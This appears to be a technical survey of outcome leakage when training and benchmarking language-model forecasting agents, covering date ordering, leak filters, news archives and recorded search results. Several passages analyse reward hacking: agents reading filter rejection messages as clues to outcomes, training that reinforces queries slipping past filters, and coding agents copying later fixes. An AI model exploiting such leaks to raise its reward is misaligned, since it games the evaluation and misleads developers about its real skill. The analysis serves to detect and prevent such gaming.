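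Sorting the questions by date prevents this reversal, but training still exposes the model to events that happened after the forecast dates of later questions. Suppose that before the primaries a candidate has a 50% chance of the nomination and, if nominated, a 60% chance of winning the election. The right forecast for the election is 30%. A model that has already trained on the outcome of the primaries can instead forecast 60% if the candidate was nominated and 0% if not. This raises its average reward from 0.79 to 0.88, even though the question's forecast date is before the primaries.

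Partial information that changes the right probability from q to q′ raises the expected reward by the average of (q′ − q)². Here the gain is 0.09, and knowing the final result would give the maximum, 0.21.

The model in this example is practising a forecast from after the primaries, so Paleka and colleagues argue that sorting by date teaches only short-range forecasting. A strict remedy would be to train on a question only if its forecast date came after every earlier training question had resolved. If questions take two months to resolve, a year of questions would provide only about six batches. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalises memorising events, but they do not propose one.

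Repeating questions is even riskier, because it exposes the model to the same outcomes again. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained on each question once, in chronological order. They report that further passes caused severe overfitting, in which the model "learns the future", but give no figures. The run in *Do Your Own Research* also made about one pass.

AlphaBet trains its model on each event as of nearly four different dates on average. After an update on one date, the weights may carry information about the outcome that helps the model with the same event at another date. The proof does not cover this, because it assumes the agent's weights stay fixed. The model trained on several dates per event still did better on new events than the one trained on a single date, so any harm from this leakage was smaller than the benefit of the extra dates.

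These leaks affect a test score only if the training and test periods overlap. Turtel and colleagues prevented overlap by placing every test forecast date after the last training question had resolved. Afifi and colleagues have a weaker requirement, that test questions resolve after all the training questions. Under that rule, a test question with a forecast date of 1 May could resolve on 1 July, after the model had trained on events from June.

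Mantic's training and test periods overlap much more. According to Thinking Machines, the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but its weights could contain the outcomes of related events from during and after the tournament. The general models it was compared with had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament began. Some of the improvement from 38.6 to 45.8 could therefore be leakage. The 3-point gain without research roughly shows how much better the model can do from its weights alone, but part of that gain may be legitimate.

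### Demonstrations written with the answer in view

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on demonstrations written by a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher can see the outcome, it can write an investigation that leads straight to the right answer. Even if the text contains nothing from after the forecast date, it may quote only the evidence that turned out to matter. A model fine-tuned on such text learns to make confident forecasts from evidence too weak to justify them.

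In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering such demonstrations. Their models use tools to look up share prices, indicators and news available on a given day, then forecast a company's return. A forecast scores 0 if its direction is wrong and up to 100 if its direction is right, depending on how close it is to the actual return. The teacher had access to the actual returns when it wrote the 4,420 demonstrations. A filter removed 512 that contained future information and another 277 that showed unreasonable forecasting, leaving 3,631.

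| Demonstrations used to train the smaller model | Validation score |
|---|---|
| None | 22.87 |
| Teacher without the answer, all demonstrations | 34.06 |
| Teacher without the answer, correct forecasts only | 39.58 |
| Teacher with the answer, unfiltered | 38.12 |
| Teacher with the answer, filtered | 42.35 |

The filter improved the score by 4.23 points even though it left fewer demonstrations. This fits the idea that leaked information makes poor training material, but Guo and colleagues did not test removing the leaky demonstrations separately from removing the unreasonable ones. Removing the unreasonable ones may account for much of the improvement. Even without the filter, the model learned more from demonstrations by a teacher that could see the answer than from the full set by a teacher that could not.

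Choosing tasks with hindsight can also make a model look skilled even if it does worse than a simple rule on ordinary tasks. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available at the time supported the price movement that followed, and they applied this filter to the training, validation and main test sets. On the main test, the smaller model scored 47.0 after reinforcement learning, while a simple rule that follows recent price trends scored 42.0. On all 412 candidate tasks from the latest period, without the filter, the smaller model scored 25.91 and the trend rule 28.33. The larger model still beat the trend rule, with a score of 35.17.

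Training could also reward the model for remembering price movements, because the training tasks date from 2011 to 2023 and the underlying Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, may have learned about many of those movements in pretraining. The test tasks begin in May 2025, after the models' release, so such memories should not directly raise the test scores.

### The missing comparison

A direct test of these predictions would train two copies of a model on the same questions and plant real outcomes in the search results of only one. Both copies would then forecast unresolved questions, and the difference in their scores would show how much the leaks had reduced accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for reinforcement learning.

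The nearest result is the filtering test by Guo and colleagues, but it concerns fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Curating the Future*, a paper on the OpenForecaster model, reports that training directly on questions generated from news lowered performance and that careful curation made the questions useful. Curation can correct several faults at once, so this result does not isolate the effect of leakage. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a follow-up, Turtel and co-authors trained a model only on "causally masked information" and improved its Brier score by 27%. This suggests that training can work when the developer hides the outcomes, but they did not compare the model with a version trained on leaky data.

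Training for coding agents offers an analogy. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) trains agents on several kinds of task, including fixing reported software bugs. If an agent's copy of a project included its later version history, the agent could copy the developers' own fix, and a reward based only on whether the fix worked would count this as a success.

MACO-RL would then train the model more on such a task, because it favours tasks that the model recently solved in about a quarter of its attempts, in order to make occasional successes more reliable. Two copied fixes in eight attempts would give that rate. The analogy with forecasting is imperfect, because a copied fix still repairs the software, whereas a forecaster that depends on finding outcomes has none to find when the question is still open.

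## Screening live search results before the model reads them

An agent that searches the web while training on resolved questions will come across outcomes unless something removes them first. Date filters alone are not enough, since El Lahib and colleagues found information from after the cutoff date on about a third of the pages that such filters let through. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded search results while prediction-market questions were still open, then repeated the queries with date filters after the markets had settled. For up to 92% of the questions, the repeated searches returned results that made the outcome nearly explicit. Many developers therefore put a leak filter between the search engine and the model.

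### How a leak filter works

A leak filter usually starts with a list of blocked sites. Afifi and colleagues never fetch pages from prediction markets or their known mirrors, which could show the market price or the result. FABench, the backtest by Wang and colleagues, blocks 14 such domains and checks each address before and after any redirect. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also describes blocking the sources that settle the questions.

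The next step is to filter by date. The search engine's date filter still helps, because without it the later steps would have to read many more pages and discard most of them. But it also loses good evidence, since it drops undated pages even if they were public before the forecast date. Afifi and colleagues add a program that reads publication dates, drops later results and deletes individual lines containing later facts. Some sources don't need this judgement because they can be restored to how they stood before the forecast. Wikipedia stores every revision, so the screening step can supply the last one before the forecast date, and a price series can be cut off at that date.

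The filter then removes menus, advertisements, lists of related articles and other content surrounding the article. Otherwise, one new headline in a sidebar could make the filter reject an old article. In FABench, a program removes most of this content, and a language model removes the rest before judging the article. The model is instructed not to delete a paragraph with later information from the article to make the page pass.

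The screening model has to judge when the text became public, so an article from May with a correction added in September should be rejected when the forecast date is in July. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to search extracts. Their audit found that 1.37% of the retrieved results still leaked after filtering.

If a page fails, the filter can cut the passages that contain later information or withhold the whole page. Cutting keeps more evidence, but the remaining text may still reveal the outcome. For example, an article with its election result removed might still discuss the winner's choice of ministers. Wang and colleagues withhold the whole page for this reason, and they also withhold pages whose timing they cannot establish. They also hide the search engine's titles and extracts, which it generates on the day of the search, and show sentences from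 the screened page instead.

### An agent trained behind three filter layers

*Do Your Own Research*, by Afifi and colleagues, uses a filter of this kind during reinforcement learning. Its agent searches during each rollout, unlike the models trained by Turtel and colleagues and by Mantic. The agent has up to ten turns and three searches, can open pages and retrieve economic data, and must end by giving a probability.

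The agent is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Its 2,113 training questions come from Polymarket, and their forecast dates all fall after the model's release and 7 to 90 days before resolution. Everything the agent retrieves passes through the blocked-site list, the date program and a final check by Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Haiku receives the question and the forecast date but not the answer. Afifi and colleagues chose it after comparing five models on labelled examples, where Haiku made no mistakes and the other four dropped too much valid evidence. They do not report how many examples they used.

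On 265 test questions, the trained agent had an average Brier score of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models did worse, by 0.019 to 0.032. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is better than all five. Missing forecasts also count as 0.25, so a model that never answered would have beaten them too. Afifi and colleagues present the result as a small model beating the frontier at about 5% of the cost, but a gap of 0.002 on 265 questions is far too small to rank two models. Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.5 with several newer models by October 2026.

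The market price scored 0.189, so the questions were at least partly predictable. On the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%, the trained agent scored 0.274 and the market scored 0.232.

Training did make the model more reliable in other ways. It gave a forecast on almost every question, up from 79%, and its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. A model can reduce this error by making less extreme forecasts, without finding better evidence, so the drop shows that the model's probabilities improved but is only weak evidence that it learned to research.

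The filter may have left the agents with too little to read. Afifi and colleagues print two rollouts on the question about Trump meeting Iranian officials. In one, the trained agent tried to open three pages, and the filter rejected two of them. One of the rejected pages held an article that the search results dated August 2024, 22 months before the forecast date. The page may also have contained newer material, or Haiku may have rejected it by mistake. In the other rollout, Claude Opus 4.5 searched three times, and two of its searches returned nothing. Two rollouts are too few to show how common this was, and the limit of three searches may have mattered as much as the filter.

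### What a rejection message can reveal

When Opus tried to open a Wikipedia article on the negotiations between Iran and the United States, it received an error that the page "contains dates after cutoff (2026-06-18)". The forecast date was 11 June, so the model could infer that the real date was later and that an article on the subject of the question mentioned 18 June. The error did not reveal whether a meeting had taken place.

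Such messages could still become a signal in training. This is an inference, as Afifi and colleagues report no sign that their agent used them. The reasoning is that an event that happens produces more new pages and updates than one that does not. Suppose a question has a 30% chance of Yes, and the filter rejects a key page 60% of the time if the event happened and 20% of the time if it did not. After a rejection, the probability of Yes is

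0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%.

When no search results are rejected, the probability of Yes is about 18%. An agent that learned this would raise its average reward by about 0.03, three times the gain from correcting a forecast that was 10 points off. On an open question, the agent would see no rejections and could take their absence as evidence for No.

Wang and colleagues return the same error, "could not fetch this URL", whether a page is blocked, withheld or merely unavailable, which hides the reason and the date. FABench still leaves a gap in the search results when it withholds a page, so an agent that asked for ten results can count them and notice that some are missing. But pages also go missing for ordinary reasons, so a gap is a much weaker clue than a message with a date in it.

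The filter can also affect what the agent searches for. In the printed rollout, the trained agent writes a reminder to avoid "outcome words" in its queries. That is sensible when a filter removes reports of outcomes, but on a question that hasn't resolved yet, it could cause the agent to miss the latest news.

### A judge that knows the answer

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that receives the question, the forecast date and the correct answer. The filter blocks anything dated after the forecast date, and anything that states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date. One model checks search results, and a stronger one checks the pages the agent opens.

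The filter stops real leaks. Asked for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three attempts without the filter. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. When Chai and colleagues turned the filter on, the scores of five models across 61 resolved questions fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that fall could come from losing legitimate evidence, which the filter also removes.

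In one example of the problem, the agent had to forecast, as of 22 January 2026, whether the film *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. *Variety* had published its final predictions, which included *Bugonia*, on 21 January, two days before the Academy announced the nominations. The filter withheld this article because the article strongly implied, correctly, that the film would be nominated. But the article was only a forecast, and it was already public on the forecast date.

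If the Academy had passed over *Bugonia*, the same article would have contradicted the answer, and the filter would have had no reason to block it. The articles the agent can read therefore depend on what happened later. Suppose that eight critics predict a nomination, two predict none, and the filter blocks half of the correct predictions. If the film is nominated, the agent reads four predictions for and two against. If it isn't, the agent reads eight for and one against, so the case for a nomination looks stronger when the answer is No.

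An ordinary forecaster would do worse with this filter than it should. A forecaster trained with it might learn to correct for the tilt by treating a prediction's absence as a sign that it came true, in which case the filter would leak the outcome. The page tool makes this easier because it returns the words "access restricted" when a page is blocked. If that page was published before the forecast date, the most likely explanation is that its content matches the answer.

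Chai and colleagues call the *Bugonia* decision a hard call, but they defend blocking too much because they think a missed leak ends the agent's reasoning, while a wrongly blocked page only makes it search for longer. They cite a question about which film would top the US box office chart on 19 March 2026. The filter missed a search result that named *Hoppers* as the weekend's leading film, perhaps because the result was listed as published in 2019. An agent that reads such a result can copy the answer. On the *Bugonia* question, by contrast, the agent went on to find other critics' forecasts and earlier award results that supported the same conclusion.

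This is a good argument for a strict filter but a weaker one for giving the judge the answer. The best reason to give the judge the answer is that it can then recognise a leak in an undated page. The argument about extra searching assumes that the web holds several copies of the same evidence and that the filter blocks some but not others. On an obscure question, the blocked page may be the only useful source.

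Chai and colleagues also had people who didn't know the filter's decisions label 150 outputs from each tool. The filter blocked all 41 leaking pages but also 14 of the 109 safe ones. With only 41 leaking pages in the sample, the true miss rate for pages could still be as high as about 7%. The filter blocked 24 of the 26 leaking search results and 4 of the 124 safe ones.

The page filter generally errs toward blocking, but it lets through pages whose date it cannot determine. On a question about Japan's Nikkei share index, it let through an undated LinkedIn post with another day's figure, and the agent submitted that figure as its forecast.

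Chai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between scores with the filter and scores on live questions. The 11 data points come from only five systems, four of them built on GPT-5.4. The correlation suggests that the filter preserves large differences between systems, but it cannot rule out that the filter biases forecasts on individual questions.

### A judge that sees neither question nor answer

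FABench's reviewer, a DeepSeek model, receives only the forecast date and the page, including its address, title and date. If the timing is unclear, it can run two searches and read three other pages, but the forecaster never sees what the reviewer finds. Blocking the *Variety* article would be unjustified, because a prediction published before the forecast date is legitimate whether or not it comes true.

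In the runs that relied on web search alone, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, with a page counted each time a search returned it. Wang and colleagues then had the model review 3,087 pages twice, at low and high reasoning effort. The decisions matched for 95.7% of them. Fourteen pages, or 0.5%, passed at low effort but leaked later information according to the high-effort review. If the reviewer withheld the usual 16% of this sample, those 14 pages would be about 3% of all the leaks. The true number could be higher, since the same model did both reviews and may have missed some leaks twice. People labeled pages for Agentic Time Machine, but not for this comparison.

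A reviewer that considers only timing can still tilt the evidence, because the outcome can affect which pages are updated and therefore withheld. Wang and colleagues argue that such a reviewer cannot tilt the evidence towards or away from the outcome, but this is true only of its judgement, not of the pages it receives. For example, if North Korea launches another missile, the editors of the launch database from the audit of date filters add the launch, and the reviewer withholds the database. If there is no launch, the database may pass unchanged. The agent would then have this source mainly when the answer is No. FABench removes this dependence on the outcome for Wikipedia and for any page that is also in its archive by supplying an old copy instead of withholding the page.

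### Archive, screened web or both

The archive holds about 20.1 million English news pages captured between September 2025 and the forecast date of 1 July 2026 by Common Crawl, an organisation that collects copies of web pages. It also contains 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. Wang and colleagues tested eight models with no search, with the archive, with the screened web, and with both. When models had both, each source filled up to half of each result list.

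They report a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. GPT-6 Astra's best result of 58.42 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.173.

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.33 | 57.57 | 58.33 | 58.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.78 | 57.24 | 58.48 | 58.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.04 | 56.48 | 57.42 | 57.48 |
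| Kimi K3 | 51.39 | 56.36 | 57.81 | 57.23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.31 | 50.48 | 50.92 | 51.78 |
| Average of all eight models | 52.98 | 55.66 | 56.51 | 56.43 |

The archive alone provides almost four fifths of the improvement from using both sources. Its pages all date from before the forecast date, so most of the benefit of searching cannot come from leaks. In the test by El Lahib and colleagues, by contrast, leak-free pages did not help at all, though that test used different questions and an older model.

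The screened web did slightly better than the archive for all eight models. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, its average lead was 0.92 points (95% interval 0.12 to 1.77). Wang and colleagues treat this lead as a rough limit on how much the leaks that the reviewer missed could have helped. The limit is reasonable but not strict. Useful pages that the archive lacks also raise the lead, while legitimate pages that the reviewer withheld lower it. If withholding those pages hurt the forecasts enough, the missed leaks could have helped by more than 0.92 points. The lead may also include ranking leakage, which no reviewer can see on a page.

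Health, technology and culture had the largest gains from adding the web. Many of these questions ask whether a planned drug approval, product release or film opening will go ahead. The web has company and regulator pages that a news archive lacks, and Wang and colleagues prefer this explanation for the gains. But such pages are also likely to change once the event takes place, so missed leaks would help the model most in these subjects. Manually checking the pages behind the gains could distinguish better coverage from leakage.

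Combining the sources brought no clear benefit over using either one alone. The combined run beat both single-source runs in 32% of cases and did worse than both in another 32%, about what a third independent run would produce.

### How FABench makes its questions

FABench generates questions for a given forecast date. An agent reads calendars published before that date to find scheduled events, such as company earnings and central bank decisions, and a template turns each event into a question. The agent also searches earlier news for one-off events, and some questions come from Polymarket. A second agent checks that each question was still open on the forecast date and reveals no later information. The first release contains 254 questions written by agents and 33 from Polymarket.

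That release did not fully follow the design. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions. For sports, geopolitics, culture, weather and some health questions, the agents searched the open web instead of sources from before 1 July.

Selecting questions that have already resolved may also leak information. The deadlines run as late as 184 days after 1 July, but every question had resolved by 17 September, so any question with a later deadline was included because it resolved early. One example is a Polymarket question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September 2026. The set includes only markets that resolved by 16 September, and this one could not have resolved No by then. The paper gives no count of such questions. They affect the level of the scores more than the comparison between archive and web, which used the same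 questions.

### Why small miss rates matter more in training

In a backtest, blocking too many search results is usually safer than missing a leak. Blocking too many makes a forecaster look worse than it is, but a developer can still compare models tested with the same filter. A missed leak makes the forecaster look better than it is, and may help some models more than others because they read different pages.

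If an agent reads ten screened pages per question, and one page in 200 reveals the outcome despite the filter, the agent would see the answer for about 5% of its forecasts. If the Brier score on those forecasts falls from 0.20 to zero, the average improves by 0.01. That improvement is small compared with the effect of an unfiltered search, but it is five times the gap between the trained agent and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Do Your Own Research*.

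The same miss rate matters more in training. The run by Afifi and colleagues had 16,896 rollouts, in groups of eight. At a 5% miss rate, the model would read the outcome in more than 800 of them. If the leaks were independent, about a third of the groups would contain at least one such rollout. GRPO would then reinforce the queries that got past the filter, raising the miss rate above the level measured before training.

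These figures are illustrative. FABench's 0.5% covers pages with any later information, many of which would not settle the question. Leaks also cluster, because several rollouts on the same question often find the same page. FABench saves and reuses each decision, which kept the total cost of its reviews to about $1,200, but a page that wrongly passes once then passes every time. A developer could watch for the problem by rechecking the filter on the queries that the trained agent writes.

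The results of *Do Your Own Research* show no sign that its agent learned to look for leaks. Its score stayed near 0.25, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. Afifi and colleagues interpret the fall as discipline, since the trained agent repeats fewer searches after empty or filtered results. Overblocking could also explain the fall. If another filtered search rarely returns anything new, training rewards the agent for stopping, even though the same search might succeed on the open web.

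*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to train with live search that avoids both errors. The agent trained on 680 questions that resolved only after training ended, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. Because the outcomes were not yet known, the developers did not need to hide them, but they also could not use them as a reward during training, so this approach needs another way to grade the attempts, such as a rubric of written criteria.

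## Frozen archives and search results recorded in advance

A developer who stores the evidence before an outcome occurs does not need to screen it for that outcome. The forecaster searches the stored copies instead of the live web, so it cannot read anything written later. This works only if each copy has a reliable capture date, the day a crawler or search service saved it.

A capture date is a safer limit than a publication date because it covers every change to the page. Let p be the day a site published a page, c the day a crawler saved a copy, and m the day of the last change that appears in that copy. Then

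p ≤ m ≤ c.

If a copy of a page was saved on or before the forecast date, it can't contain later edits, so it is clean. If the developer knows only that the page was published by that date, its text could have been changed weeks afterward. Tao and colleagues, who built ForecastGym, give the example of a game preview that a website later replaces with the final score while keeping the early date. A publication-date filter lets the new version through, but a copy saved before the game contains only the preview.

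Filtering pages by capture date leaks nothing, but it excludes pages that were public before the cutoff if no crawler had saved them by then. Filtering by publication date also loses evidence, because many pages have no date. In ForecastGym, 36.8% of the documents came with a date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day the search service returned the page. Most of these were on sports pages that used the date of an upcoming game.

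Developers have built frozen collections in three main ways:

| | General news archive | Pages collected for each question | Recorded search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Articles that a crawler saved for general use | Pages that research agents found while the question was open | Lists and text that a search service returned while the question was open |
| When work must start | Any time, if a crawler covered the period | Before the outcome | Before the outcome |
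| Can the forecaster write its own queries? | Yes | Yes, within the collection | No |
| What orders the results | The developer's own search software | Depends on the design | The search service, on the day of the recording |

### OpenForecaster's news archive

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* presents OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model from December 2025. Given an open-ended question, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, the model answers with a name and a probability. Its developers took both the questions and the evidence from CommonCrawl News, a collection of news pages that Common Crawl releases in monthly batches.

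To make the training questions, DeepSeek-V3 read about 248,000 articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and wrote up to three questions on each. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer or that were not forward-looking, and chose the best of the rest. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer word for word, despite instructions to leave it out. Llama-4-Maverick then fixed about 90% of these cases by replacing the revealing details with general terms, and a text search removed the others. The developers also dropped questions that had numerical answers or resolved before 2024, which left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions.

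The developers tested this filtering by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions filtered only for leaks improved it, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

This tests the effect of leaked outcomes in reinforcement learning more directly than the stock-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, because leak removal was a separate step. But the answers leaked through the questions, so the result doesn't show what a model learns when it can search for outcomes. The validation set also had only 207 questions.

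The reward makes it clear why a leaked answer matters so much. If the model gives its answer a probability of q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right and −q² when it is wrong, plus a bonus of 1 for a right answer. Suppose that its best guess has a chance r of being right. The expected reward is

r + 2rq − q²,

which is highest when q equals r, where it is r + r². An honest forecaster with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.24 on average. A model that copies the answer from the question with full confidence earns 2.

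The bonus is meant to encourage guessing. Without it, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for giving no real answer. A model trained without the bonus answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, assigning that answer a probability near zero. With the bonus, the rate fell to about 4%.

The model receives as evidence up to five extracts from articles dated at least one month before the question's resolution date. This gap allows for small errors in the dates and for outcomes that newspapers report a little late. In tests on several models, the extracts still raised accuracy by 9 to 18%.

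A one-month gap is not always enough, because an article can report an event long after it happened. For the test questions, the developers had Grok 4.1 Fast search the web for the earliest date on which each outcome was known. They kept the 64% of questions that had resolved in May 2025 or later. They did not check the training questions this way because of the cost. If a training question's outcome was public two months before the article about it, the evidence may contain the answer.

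Because of the gap, a question can also be newer than the articles available to the model. One sample question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and according to its background note, parliament is scheduled to vote on a new one. The newest article would be from mid-June, so if parliament scheduled the vote only in July, the note contains information newer than any of the articles.

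The developers trained on events up to April 2025, when the weights of Qwen3 came out, and tested on events from May to August, so the weights could not contain the test outcomes. Some of the training outcomes could still be in the weights, because the training questions begin in January 2024 and Qwen3 has no official cutoff. When asked for its cutoff, the model usually answers October 2023 or June 2024. The developers accept this risk in training, but it means that the model may sometimes have been rewarded for recalling outcomes instead of forecasting them.

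They also trained for five passes in random order, after finding no notable difference between random and chronological order. But Turtel and colleagues had reported severe overfitting when they repeated questions. The two projects used different models and kinds of question, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

On 302 test questions from five news outlets that were not in the training set, OpenForecaster had a better probability score than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. OpenForecaster named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other models. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b clearly did better than OpenForecaster.

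### Forecast-Dojo and its article dates

OpenForecaster receives its extracts in the prompt and does not search. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive that an agent can search. AlphaBet trained in this environment, which contains 18.8 million English articles from CommonCrawl News, dated March 2025 to May 2026, and 1,568 resolved Polymarket events, each posed as a question at several dates.

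Common Crawl records when it saved each article, but Forecast-Dojo uses that time to date only 13.1% of them. It dates 58.6% by the publication date in the page's code and 28.3% by the modification date. Although the archive is frozen, its date limit can therefore let through later information, as a search engine's can. For example, if a newspaper publishes an article on 1 May, adds an outcome on 8 May without changing the date in the code, and Common Crawl saves the page on 10 May, an agent forecasting as of 2 May could read the outcome.

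The risk of leakage is smaller than on the live web because the saved copies exclude changes made after the crawl. How much smaller depends on how long Common Crawl usually takes to save a new article, which Ye and colleagues do not report. Dating every article by its crawl time would remove the remaining risk, but the agent would lose articles that Common Crawl saved late.

Ye and colleagues also set the last forecast date at least two days before the market closes, because reports on the final day may already reveal the result and time zones can blur the boundary between that day and the one before. They then screen each event for leaks. A model writes 8 to 14 search queries, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 15 highest-ranked articles without access to the recorded outcome. If it finds signs of the outcome, they drop the event.

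However, the instructions for writing those queries forbid searching for the outcome. An agent in training has no such restriction and gets more reward when its queries find outcomes, so the screen could miss an article that the trained agent would find. Running the screen again on the agent's own queries would be a stronger test.

The results suggest that direct leaks are rare. If the archive often revealed outcomes, models should catch up with the market as an event approaches its end. On Forecast-Dojo's scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better, the 12 models with search had an average Brier score of 0.670 early in an event and 0.606 late. The market improved from 0.597 to 0.438, so its lead more than doubled. Occasional or weak leaks could exist without changing this pattern.

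Ye and colleagues also used the outcomes to choose events. They dropped an event if the market had given the correct outcome an average probability above about 95%, but kept it if the market had been equally certain of a wrong outcome. They also dropped events with little price movement unless the price had moved towards the correct outcome. These rules removed 45 of 423 candidate test events and made the market look slightly less accurate than it was, but it still beat every model.

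As a first test of training, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a larger model's research. Its Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771, so most of the improvement came from correcting forecasts that had been worse than a uniform guess.

Hindcast, also from 2026, replays prediction markets against a frozen archive of Reddit posts. Reddit includes rumours and specialist discussions that newspapers leave out, and each post has a creation time. But users can edit posts later, and votes and replies keep accumulating, so a Reddit archive needs capture dates as much as a news archive does. If the search software ranked posts by votes counted after the outcome, it would introduce ranking leakage. Tao and colleagues cite Hindcast as one of two studies in which giving a model evidence could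 make its forecasts worse.

### Collecting pages while the question is open

A general archive may contain little about a particular question. For Bench to the Future, a question set from 2025, FutureSearch instead had research agents collect everything they could find about each question at the time of the forecast. They usually found 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question. Most led to news articles, but others led to datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. FutureSearch stored the text, which its forecasting agents later searched without access to the internet.

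The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million web addresses. FutureSearch has since completed a second set with 1,500 questions and about 15 million web addresses. BTF-2, by Liptay and colleagues (2026), also records what each agent does, which Ye and colleagues say helps researchers tell poor research from poor judgement.

Storing pages fixes their text but not necessarily the order in which a search returns them. Tao and colleagues point out that Bench to the Future used live Google search to find pages within its collection. When an agent opens perhaps ten of more than 10,000 stored pages, the search order determines most of what it reads.

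Later events can affect the order of search results in two ways. Articles whose predictions came true may attract more links and clicks and so rank higher, which is the usual form of ranking leakage. Google also matches a query against the current version of a page. Suppose FutureSearch saved a profile of Zohran Mamdani in June 2025 and the website later added his election victory. A search for the next mayor of New York might now rank the profile higher because of the added text. The agent would receive the June copy, which does not mention the victory, but the page's position would still reflect the victory.

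These mechanisms follow from the design, and Tao and colleagues say only that the ranking could change. A developer can avoid this change by using search software that existed before the forecast date and relies only on the stored text. Forecast-Dojo takes this approach. An embedding model turns each article and query into a list of numbers, and the software ranks articles by how closely their numbers match the query's, without using clicks or links.

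### Recording what the search service returned

ForecastGym stores the search results themselves. From 14 September 2026, Tao and colleagues followed 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Every two days for two weeks, they sent queries about each question to four commercial search services (Tavily, Exa, Parallel and Serper, which returns Google's results) and saved the results.

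Each time, a model wrote up to four queries covering the source that would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. If a service's results left something out, the model could send up to two more queries. Collection stopped before the event began.

After the outcomes were known, forecasters read the recorded search results in chronological order. Each result was available on the day it was recorded, whatever date the page showed, and the search service had selected it that day. Later events therefore could not affect the text or the ranking.

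Choosing the questions while they were open also prevents nearly all selection by resolution. Tao and colleagues could score 144 of the 150 questions, since one was cancelled and five had not settled yet. They required every question to close within 14 days, so early and late outcomes had almost the same chance of being scored.

ForecastGym still removes some results before a forecaster reads them. It hides any that show the market price, since a model could copy it. It also hides results dated later than the recording, even though they must have been public when they were recorded. This removes a little legitimate evidence, such as a game preview that carries the date of the game.

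### The same searches after the outcome

Tao and colleagues repeated some of the searches for 60 settled questions to find out whether a developer could have done them afterwards. They used two queries per question, one for recent news and one for evidence against the likely outcome. They ran each query once without a date limit and once with the service's own filter set to the time of the last recording. Parallel had no suitable filter, because its date setting can only exclude older pages.

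A model with access to the outcome checked the results for leaks. It counted an item as leaking if its content included information from after the recording, regardless of the date on the page. It counted a question as revealed if the leaking items nearly stated the outcome. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the filtered results and from Tavily's original recordings.

| Search results | Leaking items, no filter | Leaking items, date filter | Questions revealed, no filter | Questions revealed, date filter | Brier score |
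|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 3% | – | 10% | – | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, repeated | 37% | – | 90% | – | – |

The Brier scores in the repeated rows are for filtered results.

Exa's filter removed every result dated after the limit but kept undated results, which made up 61% of what remained. This is why filtering did not reduce the share of questions whose answers were revealed. Serper's filter let through some results dated after the limit, which made up 12% of its results. Tavily gives no dates, so nobody can check its filter from the results.

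The recorded results should contain no later information, yet the judge flagged 3% of the items and classified the answers to 10% of the questions as revealed. Tao and colleagues explain that most of these flags had one of two causes. Sometimes the answer was effectively public before the question closed, as when a film's review score was already above the threshold. In other cases the judge was wrong, as when it mistook a report on an earlier game for one on the game in question. The 10% roughly estimates how often the judge would flag a question when nothing has leaked, and the rate for the repeated searches is far higher.

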